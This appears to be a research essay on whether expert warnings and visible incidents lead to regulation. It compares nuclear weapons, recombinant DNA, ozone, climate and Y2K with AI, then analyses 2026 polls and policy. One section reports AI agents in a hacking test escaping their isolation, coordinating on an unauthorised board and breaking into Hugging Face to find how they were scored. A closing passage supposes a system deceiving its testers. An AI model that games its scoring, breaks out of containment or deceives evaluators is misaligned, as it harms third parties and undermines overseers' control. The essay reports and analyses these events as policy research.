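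The same scientists won a smaller fight at home. In October 1945 Congress began considering a bill that would have given the military a share in controlling atomic energy and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Representatives from the bomb project's four main sites went to Washington and met senators three times a week, according to the science writer Garisto. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and in 1946 Congress put civilians in charge instead. Congress could grant the scientists' request through legislation alone, without Soviet agreement.

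International limits took much longer. Public opinion grew more hawkish as the Cold War deepened, and the United States developed the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Nuclear Protest Movements* argues that anti-nuclear protesters helped to stigmatise the bomb, which made it harder for governments to use it again. If so, the warnings achieved much without a treaty, though fear of retaliation could also explain why no country has dropped a nuclear bomb in war since 1945.

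### A hundred million people watch a nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri who live through a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared that frightened viewers would turn against nuclear deterrence.

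*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed the research on the television film *The Day After*. More than a dozen studies looked for changes in people's views on nuclear policy, at times ranging from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found any. People did think about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. They also became more pessimistic about whether they would survive a nuclear war and whether there would be enough food and medical care afterwards.

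On the night ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986, *Before and after the day after*) telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after it aired. The only surprise was a change in President Reagan's favour, which they call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. One possible reason is that ABC followed the film with an interview in which the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that American policy already aimed to prevent such a war.

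Some of the film's effects did point towards action. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. Afterwards, people were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched, even though they had less faith that their actions would help. Fiske reports that people did contact antinuclear groups, mainly for information.

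Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film. The researchers attribute this to the film's publicity. But that autumn was also one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, so the news could have had the same effect.

The film had little room to increase support for a freeze, because about 77 percent of Americans already favoured one. Fiske found that most of them did nothing about it. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average. Yet Americans rarely worried about it, and very few wrote letters, gave money or signed petitions. The few who became activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it. Today's polls on AI show the same gap between what people fear and what they do.

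The film's reputation rests largely on its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Euronews' headline, *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023), credits the film alone, while Craig's *The Day After* (2023) credits it along with other events of that autumn for a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

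Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research into a defence against Soviet ones. The other events of that autumn included a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real attack, which might have alarmed any president. The film may well have moved Reagan, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the other events.

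### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and make people ill, although nobody had seen this happen.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they could assess the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, some scientists protested but all of them complied. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work with precautions. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

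The 1974 pause in some recombinant DNA experiments was easier to arrange partly because the scientists who called for it were also the ones who had to stop. They lost some months of work, and hardly any companies stood to lose money. Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976. A pause would have been much harder to arrange a few years later. By contrast, most signers of the 2023 AI pause letter were asking somebody else to stop, and ChatGPT already had customers.

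Asilomar was a meeting of experts, and some citizens felt it had left them out. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to ban the research at Harvard and MIT. After two angry public hearings, the council asked for a review board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research, but the city manager rejected this idea because it would set members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976).

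The manager appointed seven residents, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. Cambridge Day describes them as working like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months and hearing both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

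In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. One addition, described by the National Library of Medicine, put laboratory technicians on the safety committees. In February the council voted down Vellucci's ban and made almost all of the recommendations law, and Vellucci voted for them. Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the panel.

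The panel's work is encouraging for anyone who doubts that ordinary people can judge a dispute between scientists, but the residents needed about 100 hours each. Few voters or legislators will spend that long on AI. The panel also had a narrow question to answer, about particular laboratories in its own city, and it could start from national guidelines. Seven residents might not be able to agree on whether to limit superintelligence.

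Congress didn't follow Cambridge's example. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA over a few years, and a national law seemed inevitable in 1977, but none of the bills passed. Most American researchers worked under the conditions attached to their grants.

### Ozone and the substitute

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The danger was invisible, like that of escaped bacteria, but this time a large industry stood to lose sales. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, had about a quarter of the market.

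The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when damage to the ozone layer was still only a prediction. In March 1985, 28 countries adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to share information and to regulate CFCs if the scientific evidence clearly justified it. EARTH magazine's *Montreal Protocol Signed* points out that this was two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

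Binding international limits on CFCs came after scientists discovered the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production and use roughly in half by the end of the century. Governments had changed spray cans and held talks on the basis of a theory, but they agreed to expensive cuts only once they had evidence of damage. They still acted before scientists had settled that CFCs caused the hole.

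The first version of the treaty was too weak to save the ozone layer. David Fahey, who co-chaired the treaty's scientific panel, calls that version a "brake pedal" that would only have slowed the crash, in Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn't The Political Football* (2017). But governments could strengthen the treaty as they learned more. They extended it to more chemicals, required deeper cuts, and have since stopped 99 percent of world production of ozone-destroying substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

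In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke argues that public opinion may not have driven the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, at all. Pielke also argues that the record gives weak support to each step of the usual account, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed the treaty and companies then invented replacements. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified its main replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. According to The Revelator, DuPont and the rest of the industry still disputed the science and fought regulation until they could see that replacing CFCs would be affordable.

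The warnings probably helped produce the substitutes, though. A company with a profitable product has little reason to look for a replacement unless it expects regulation or a loss of customers, and DuPont found a substitute for CFCs two years after the first warning. The early, modest rules may therefore have mattered less because they reduced CFC emissions than because they led chemists and executives to prepare for stricter rules.

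### Climate change and the long wait

The best-known warning about climate change had more visible evidence behind it than the ozone warning did. The physicist James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute, testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe heat wave. Crops were failing, and parts of the Mississippi were too shallow for barges. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began and, with high confidence, that the greenhouse effect was the cause.

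Hansen's testimony made headlines around the world, and within weeks members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*. Grist's *A Climate Hero* notes that all of that year's climate bills failed. The public was not the main obstacle, since about six in ten Americans told Gallup in 1989 that they worried about the greenhouse effect at least a fair amount.

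Britain passed its climate law in 2008, 20 years after Hansen spoke. The US Senate never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits for rich countries. In 2022, after 34 years, Congress passed its first large climate law, which relied mainly on subsidies instead of limits.

*Losing Earth* claims that governments came within a few signatures of a binding climate agreement by 1989, when conditions "could not have been more favorable". Even if they were that close to signing, countries would then have had to replace the coal, oil and gas that ran their power stations, cars and factories, and there was no cheap substitute on sale. Companies that sold these fuels had much more to lose than DuPont did, and Grist describes an industry campaign against climate science in the decades that followed.

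Evidence didn't end the dispute either. On the thirtieth anniversary of Hansen's testimony, two associates of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the rapid warming he predicted "hasn't happened" (State of the Planet, 2018).

### Conditions that recur

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Physicists who built the bomb | Biologists doing the research | Outside chemists | Climate scientists |
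| What people could see | Two destroyed cities | Nothing | Nothing at first, then measurements of the hole | Heat and drought with a disputed cause |
| Cost of the remedy | Giving up a military advantage | Months of delay and safer laboratories | Moderate, once substitutes existed | Changing how whole economies get energy |
| Main opponents | Rival governments | Some scientists | Chemical companies, until the mid-1980s | Fuel companies and many politicians |
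| First warning to binding rules | 19 years, for a partial test ban | 2 years, for research grants | 13 years, for a treaty | 20 years in Britain, 34 in the United States for a law based on subsidies |

Neither visible harm nor public concern explains which warnings worked. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, but efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control still failed, while biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments over a kind of accident that had never happened. Most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze and didn't get one.

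A better explanation is how much the remedy required people to give up. In the two successful cases, the people who had to change could do so without losing much, and the first rules were mild enough to accept and easy to tighten later. It also helped that there were few people to persuade. A few laboratories did most of the DNA work and a few companies made most of the CFCs, whereas nearly everyone burns fuel.

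AI resembles the successes in that only a handful of companies build the most powerful systems. It resembles the failures in that those companies are rivals with a lot of money at stake, their governments are rivals too, and nothing like DuPont's replacement exists. The closest equivalent would be a kind of AI that brings most of the expected benefits without the danger and costs no more to build. On this reading, campaigners are more likely to win requirements for safety tests and incident reports soon, and tighten them later, than to win a halt at the first attempt.

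Four cases are very weak evidence for any of this. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with whether warnings succeed and is present in each case with a probability of one half. It will still match all four outcomes by luck with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A historian who tries out ten such conditions, each independent of the others, will find at least one perfect match with a probability of

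1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

Historians also judge these cases knowing how they ended. CFC substitutes look affordable now because companies switched to them, but in 1980 the industry said they were not. Whether a case was a success or a failure is also a judgement. Somebody who thinks the scientists' appeals kept nuclear weapons unused for 80 years would count the case in the first column as a success. Other cases, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, might suggest different conditions.

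Zaidi and Dafoe treat the fight over international control of nuclear weapons as a single case, and recommend learning from how people made decisions along the way rather than from the outcome. They also list ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies lead its development, its accident risks are harder to grasp, and inspectors would find it harder to check whether a country was keeping a promise.

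### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning that works can damage the reputation of the people who gave it. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned that this might disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the problem soon became a punch line (Uenuma 2019, *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke*).

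A quiet day is almost exactly what people should have expected if the danger was real and the repairs were good. Suppose someone gave even odds that the bug would have caused a disaster if nobody had fixed it, and thought that the repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing one. After a quiet new year, the probability that the danger had been real is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

The probability has barely moved from 50 percent, so it was a mistake to conclude from the calm alone either that the warning was a hoax or that the repairs had prevented a disaster.

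Sceptics have better evidence than that, because South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare and had few problems. If someone thinks that an unprepared country had only a 30 percent chance of escaping a real danger, a quiet new year there lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50 to 23 percent. The Conversation replies that software companies had sent their fixes around the world, so the unprepared benefited from other people's work. Newsday adds that many countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Both replies raise the 30 percent figure, but nobody knows by how much.

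The economist John Quiggin, who had predicted few serious failures, complains that there was almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the Y2K problem was or whether the repairs were worth their cost (Quiggin, in *Y2K*). This is the strongest criticism, but programmers did find and fix many real faults, so some of the spending was surely necessary. Some may have gone on systems that people could have repaired cheaply after they failed, as many small businesses and schools planned to do.

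In the recombinant DNA case, too, nobody can say whether the precautions prevented an accident or there was never much danger. No engineered bacterium caused an epidemic, and the authorities later relaxed the rules. Ozone is different because scientists could measure the damage as it happened and calculate how much worse it would have become without restrictions.

If AI developers and regulators prevent a catastrophe, voters may likewise see only the burden of the rules and vote for somebody who promises to scrap them. But campaigners could misuse this argument to explain away any predicted disaster that doesn't happen. The programmers who worked on the year 2000 problem could point to faults they had found before the deadline. Public records of failed safety tests and near misses would provide similar evidence for AI, and would also show if there was little to prevent.

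## Do visible incidents persuade where arguments did not?

Before 2025, people who warned about AI had few incidents to point to. Since then the public has heard about teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots, strangers who turned ordinary photographs into sexual images, and AI agents that broke into a company's computers. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that draws public and political attention to a problem.

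### From a disaster to a law

Thomas Birkland (1997) developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and a nuclear accident. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so an oil company can't prepare a reply before pictures of a spill appear on the evening news, as it could for a critical report it had seen months in advance.

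By early 1989, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law, partly because members disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. The same dispute has held up federal rules for AI. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the final version of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it, and left the state laws in place.

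Few disasters lead so directly to a law. John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the book behind the Multiple Streams Framework that Schiff applied to government documents on AI. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice a problem through statistics, complaints or a crisis. Specialists spend years refining proposals, often without a particular crisis in mind. The political mood changes for separate reasons, such as an election. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window", which usually closes soon. Someone with a finished proposal can then present it as the answer to the problem, but anyone who starts drafting after the disaster may be too late.

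Kingdon also thought that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has more effect if it confirms something people already suspected, or if similar incidents follow. Birkland found that an event also has more effect when an organised group is pressing for change. Accidents have less effect where two organised camps can each fit the event to their own story, as happened after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979.

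### Teenagers and chatbots

In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the availability heuristic. They also cite the "self-reference effect", the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Most adults, for example, remember feeling alone as a teenager.

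The search data provide some evidence, but not much. Services that track searches usually report them relative to the peak, so "near zero" before August 2025 may still mean thousands of searches. Students, journalists and lobbyists also look up regulation when it is in the news.

Legislators' actions are better evidence. In September 2025, bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. In October, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

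This fits Kingdon's account well, because the bill already existed. A state senator had introduced it in January 2025, and it had passed one chamber before Raine's parents sued. Sewell Setzer had died in 2024, and his mother was campaigning for the bill. But it might have become law without the news about Raine, so we can't tell how much that news mattered. Opposition to stricter rules also persisted despite two deaths and a great deal of publicity. On the day Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed another that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

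### Sexualised deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and, in some cases, children. The British media regulator opened an investigation within weeks. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims of such images sue. It had passed an earlier version in 2024, which the House of Representatives never took up, so senators already had a text when the scandal broke.

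Deepfakes are an easy case for legislators because each image has a victim and a maker, almost nobody defends the practice in public, and a ban costs most companies little. The scandal may have made politicians more willing to hear about other dangers from AI, as García Martínez found in briefings for ControlAI, but it was not evidence that people could lose control of AI.

### Agents that broke into a company

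The incident of July 2026 did provide some evidence of that kind. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test was scored.

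The break-in is relevant to two of the claims behind warnings of existential risk. The agents pursued a good score in a way their developers did not want, which is the problem Stuart Russell described, and the barriers around them failed. But people regained control, and METR did not find that the agents were trying to harm anyone. Sceptics could reasonably call the break-in a serious security failure, and campaigners an early sign of something worse. OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

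The break-in was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It showed that greater harm was possible, but the immediate victim was a company and nobody was hurt. The public also didn't see it happen. Reuters reports that neither company knew about the hack at first. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of it.

Even people who worry about AI may not mention a real incident. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, for an October article on AP-NORC's poll. According to the article, which Fortune carried as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), his main concern was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. His example of robots killing people was *The Terminator*. He is only one person, but he evidently found a 1984 film easier to recall than a real incident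 from that summer.

### The same question, before and after

To find out whether the break-in changed opinions, we need answers to the same question from before and after it. Comparing answers to different questions can be badly misleading. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. In September, 64 percent gave AP-NORC a similar answer. Comparing these two figures would suggest that the news of agents breaking into a company had reassured people.

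Two polls from 2026 also asked different questions, so comparing them could exaggerate the change in opinion. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. By mid-September, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

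YouGov's longest-running question is how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In its second poll on this in 2023, 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned. In the first, YouGov had begun with questions about a pause in AI development, which might have made people more negative, but removing them hardly changed the result.

The combined share was therefore 46 percent in 2023. It fell to 37 percent by March 2025, while AI was becoming much more capable, then rose to 43 percent by June (YouGov, 2025), before the news about Adam Raine. Because concern rose six points in the three months before that news, a six-point change after an incident does not on its own show that the incident caused it.

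YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks down the September 2026 results by political outlook. The table shows them alongside results from other questions that pollsters have repeated.

| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
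| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI is one of the five issues the government should focus on | Navigator Research | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, early October 2026 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

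The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could easily be due to chance, because the poll's margin of error is about 4 points. The August poll also took place after the break-in, so it doesn't show what people thought beforehand.

Navigator's result is the clearest sign of a change. The share choosing AI grew by about half a point a month from December 2025 to August 2026, then by about five points a month until early October. But this measures salience, so people may have moved AI up their list without becoming more afraid of it.

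In YouGov's polling on extinction from AI, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, and nearly all the increase since then has been among liberals. An incident that frightened everyone should have moved both groups. Liberals may have connected AI with Donald Trump, who opposes slowing it down, or conservatives may have trusted the government to handle it. Because the polls were three years apart, we can't tell whether liberals changed their minds before or after the break-in.

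### Why one poll rose and another stood still

In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes rising concern in its title, but nine days later the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that expectations of harm and good were "little changed" since March.

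Both can be true because the questions measure different things. Quinnipiac asks whether people expect more harm or more good, so its results don't change when someone who already expected more harm becomes more alarmed. Suppose that 55 out of 100 people expect more harm in both March and September, but the number of them who consider the risks very serious rises from 30 to 45. A question about seriousness would show a 15-point rise that Quinnipiac's question would miss.

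Quinnipiac also asks about people's day-to-day lives, which a break-in at a software company hardly affects. In its late-spring poll, YouGov found that 37 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 35 percent expected a negative one. For the economy, 17 percent expected mostly or entirely positive effects and 41 percent expected negative ones. Marta, the nurse, could read about the break-in, decide that AI is dangerous for the world, and still find that it saves her an hour of paperwork.

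Sampling error may also account for some of the difference. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March and 1,202 in September, so the 2-point fall has a margin of error of about 4 points. The true figure could have risen by about 2 points, but a large rise is unlikely.

According to tables from YouGov (2026), its late August poll covered adult citizens, while its September poll covered registered voters. Registered voters tend to be older and better educated than other citizens, so anyone measuring a trend between the two polls should compare only the registered voters in each.

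Pollsters can avoid this problem by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI in February and March and again in June and July, and 93 percent of people were interviewed both times. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the public reaction to the break-in. A third round would be better evidence of the break-in's effect than any poll in the table.

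### What else happened that summer

Even a perfect series of polls would not prove that the break-in caused a change, because other news broke at the same time. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Heads of AI companies called for slower development, and 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the story. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of such warnings. Data centres had also become an issue in American election campaigns.

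Americans were becoming more worried about jobs before these incidents. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62 to 75 percent. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a similar rise, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Park also describes growing worry about the environment and schools, which was also unrelated to the break-in.

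All these changes could have happened because AI had become more capable. A system that can take over much of an office's work can also get into another company's computers, and it is likely to alarm the people who built it. Job fears would then have risen alongside the incident and the warnings even if no citizen had ever heard of Hugging Face.

The timing in Navigator's series is another reason for caution. The share naming AI as a priority kept growing through September, when the warnings and the election campaign were at their height. If the break-in alone had caused the rise, most of it should have come soon after the news. The break-in may still have prompted some of that month's warnings, and it gave journalists a real event with which to illustrate them. Incidents and arguments probably persuade better together than separately, much as Kingdon thought that a crisis has the most effect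 when it confirms an earlier suspicion.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of incidents from the effect of arguments. Researchers would randomly assign people to read METR's findings, an expert's argument about loss of control, both, or neither, and question them again a month later. A cheaper method is to take a survey that was already under way when news of an incident broke and compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. Apart from the incident, both groups would have experienced nearly the same events that summer.

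### A lawsuit and an election

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). This is the official response most directly tied to the incident. It was also much easier than passing a new law, because a state can sue under existing laws without a majority in the legislature. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, but a court can only judge what OpenAI did, and the case could take years.

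The midterm elections two weeks earlier are harder to interpret. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly present harms, and the teenagers' deaths seem to have influenced the campaign more than the break-in did.

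AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, finds little sign that it did outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the polls, in which few voters ranked AI among their top issues or thought that either party would handle it better. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so even several thousand votes about AI in each district would rarely have changed the winner.

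Transformer also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well. Politicians will notice this, but it is weak evidence about voters. Campaign groups often back likely winners, and when one party does very well, a group that mostly backed that party will appear successful whatever its cause. To measure the groups' influence, researchers would have to compare candidates the groups supported with similar candidates they did not support.

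The election may matter more for what Congress can do than for what it revealed about voters. In Kingdon's terms, the problem is now widely recognized, several bills are ready, and the politics changed in November. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. That may give him a reason to compromise, though he has less to fear from voters because he cannot run again.

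### The British response

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, reports that he warned AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

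This gives loss of control considerably more prominence than British governments had given it before, and it came four months after the break-in. The incident may have helped, but Burnham's main argument was about self-improving AI, and campaigners and researchers had been making that argument for years. ControlAI had briefed more than a hundred British politicians by then, and British voters had become more worried in September.

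The compact also doesn't commit Britain to a law. A parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Agreeing on principles with other governments may make a later law more effective, since companies can move to other countries. It also lets a government respond to public alarm without yet deciding what any company must do.

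### The danger of waiting for accidents

Public attention fades after an incident, so campaigners have reason not to save their effort for the next one, even if incidents make laws more likely. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people discover a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realise how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. Searches for "AI extinction" followed this pattern in 2023. If Navigator's figure for AI has fallen back by the spring of 2027, members of Congress will have less reason to take on the industry, whatever they said in the autumn.

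Laws passed after an accident also tend to fit that accident. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 without enough lifeboats, campaigners demanded a place in a boat for everyone on board. In 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, an unstable passenger ship in Chicago, added boats and rafts, and the extra weight on deck made the ship even less stable. A few weeks later it rolled over at its dock, and 844 people died.

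Something similar could happen with AI. Rules about suicidal users will not stop an agent from breaking out of a test. Stricter isolation of tests would help prevent another incident like the Hugging Face one, but it would not help when developers release a model they wrongly consider safe. Requirements to report incidents and let outsiders examine safety plans are less tied to a single accident, so they are better suited to a bill prepared in advance.

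Campaigners who depend on incidents also have a reason to exaggerate them. Someone who tells voters that the agents tried to take over the world will lose their trust when they learn that the agents were mostly trying to get the scoring rules of a test.

The most serious objection is that the worst disaster might come without a smaller one first. Suppose that each serious AI incident has a probability *q* of being a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. If incidents are independent, the chance of having at least *n* survivable ones before the first catastrophe is

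(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The chance of at least five warnings is 95 percent if *q* is 1 percent, but only 17 percent if *q* is 30 percent. At the higher value, there would be no warning at all in nearly a third of cases.

Nobody knows how likely a smaller, visible incident is to come before a catastrophe, and the likelihood probably differs between dangers. Criminals commit AI fraud on every scale, so society sees many small cases before a large one. An engineered virus, however, could kill millions at the first attempt. Loss of control could give the least warning, because a system capable of deceiving its testers might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Developers would meanwhile correct the failures they noticed, leaving those hardest to detect.

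The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against this bleak view. The agents were capable enough to cause trouble but not to hide it for long, so their developers got a warning while the harm was still fairly small. Other systems may also give such warnings, especially if companies have to report what goes wrong in tests. But more capable agents might leave fewer traces, so a government that acts only after visible incidents is relying on small ones to keep coming before a large one.
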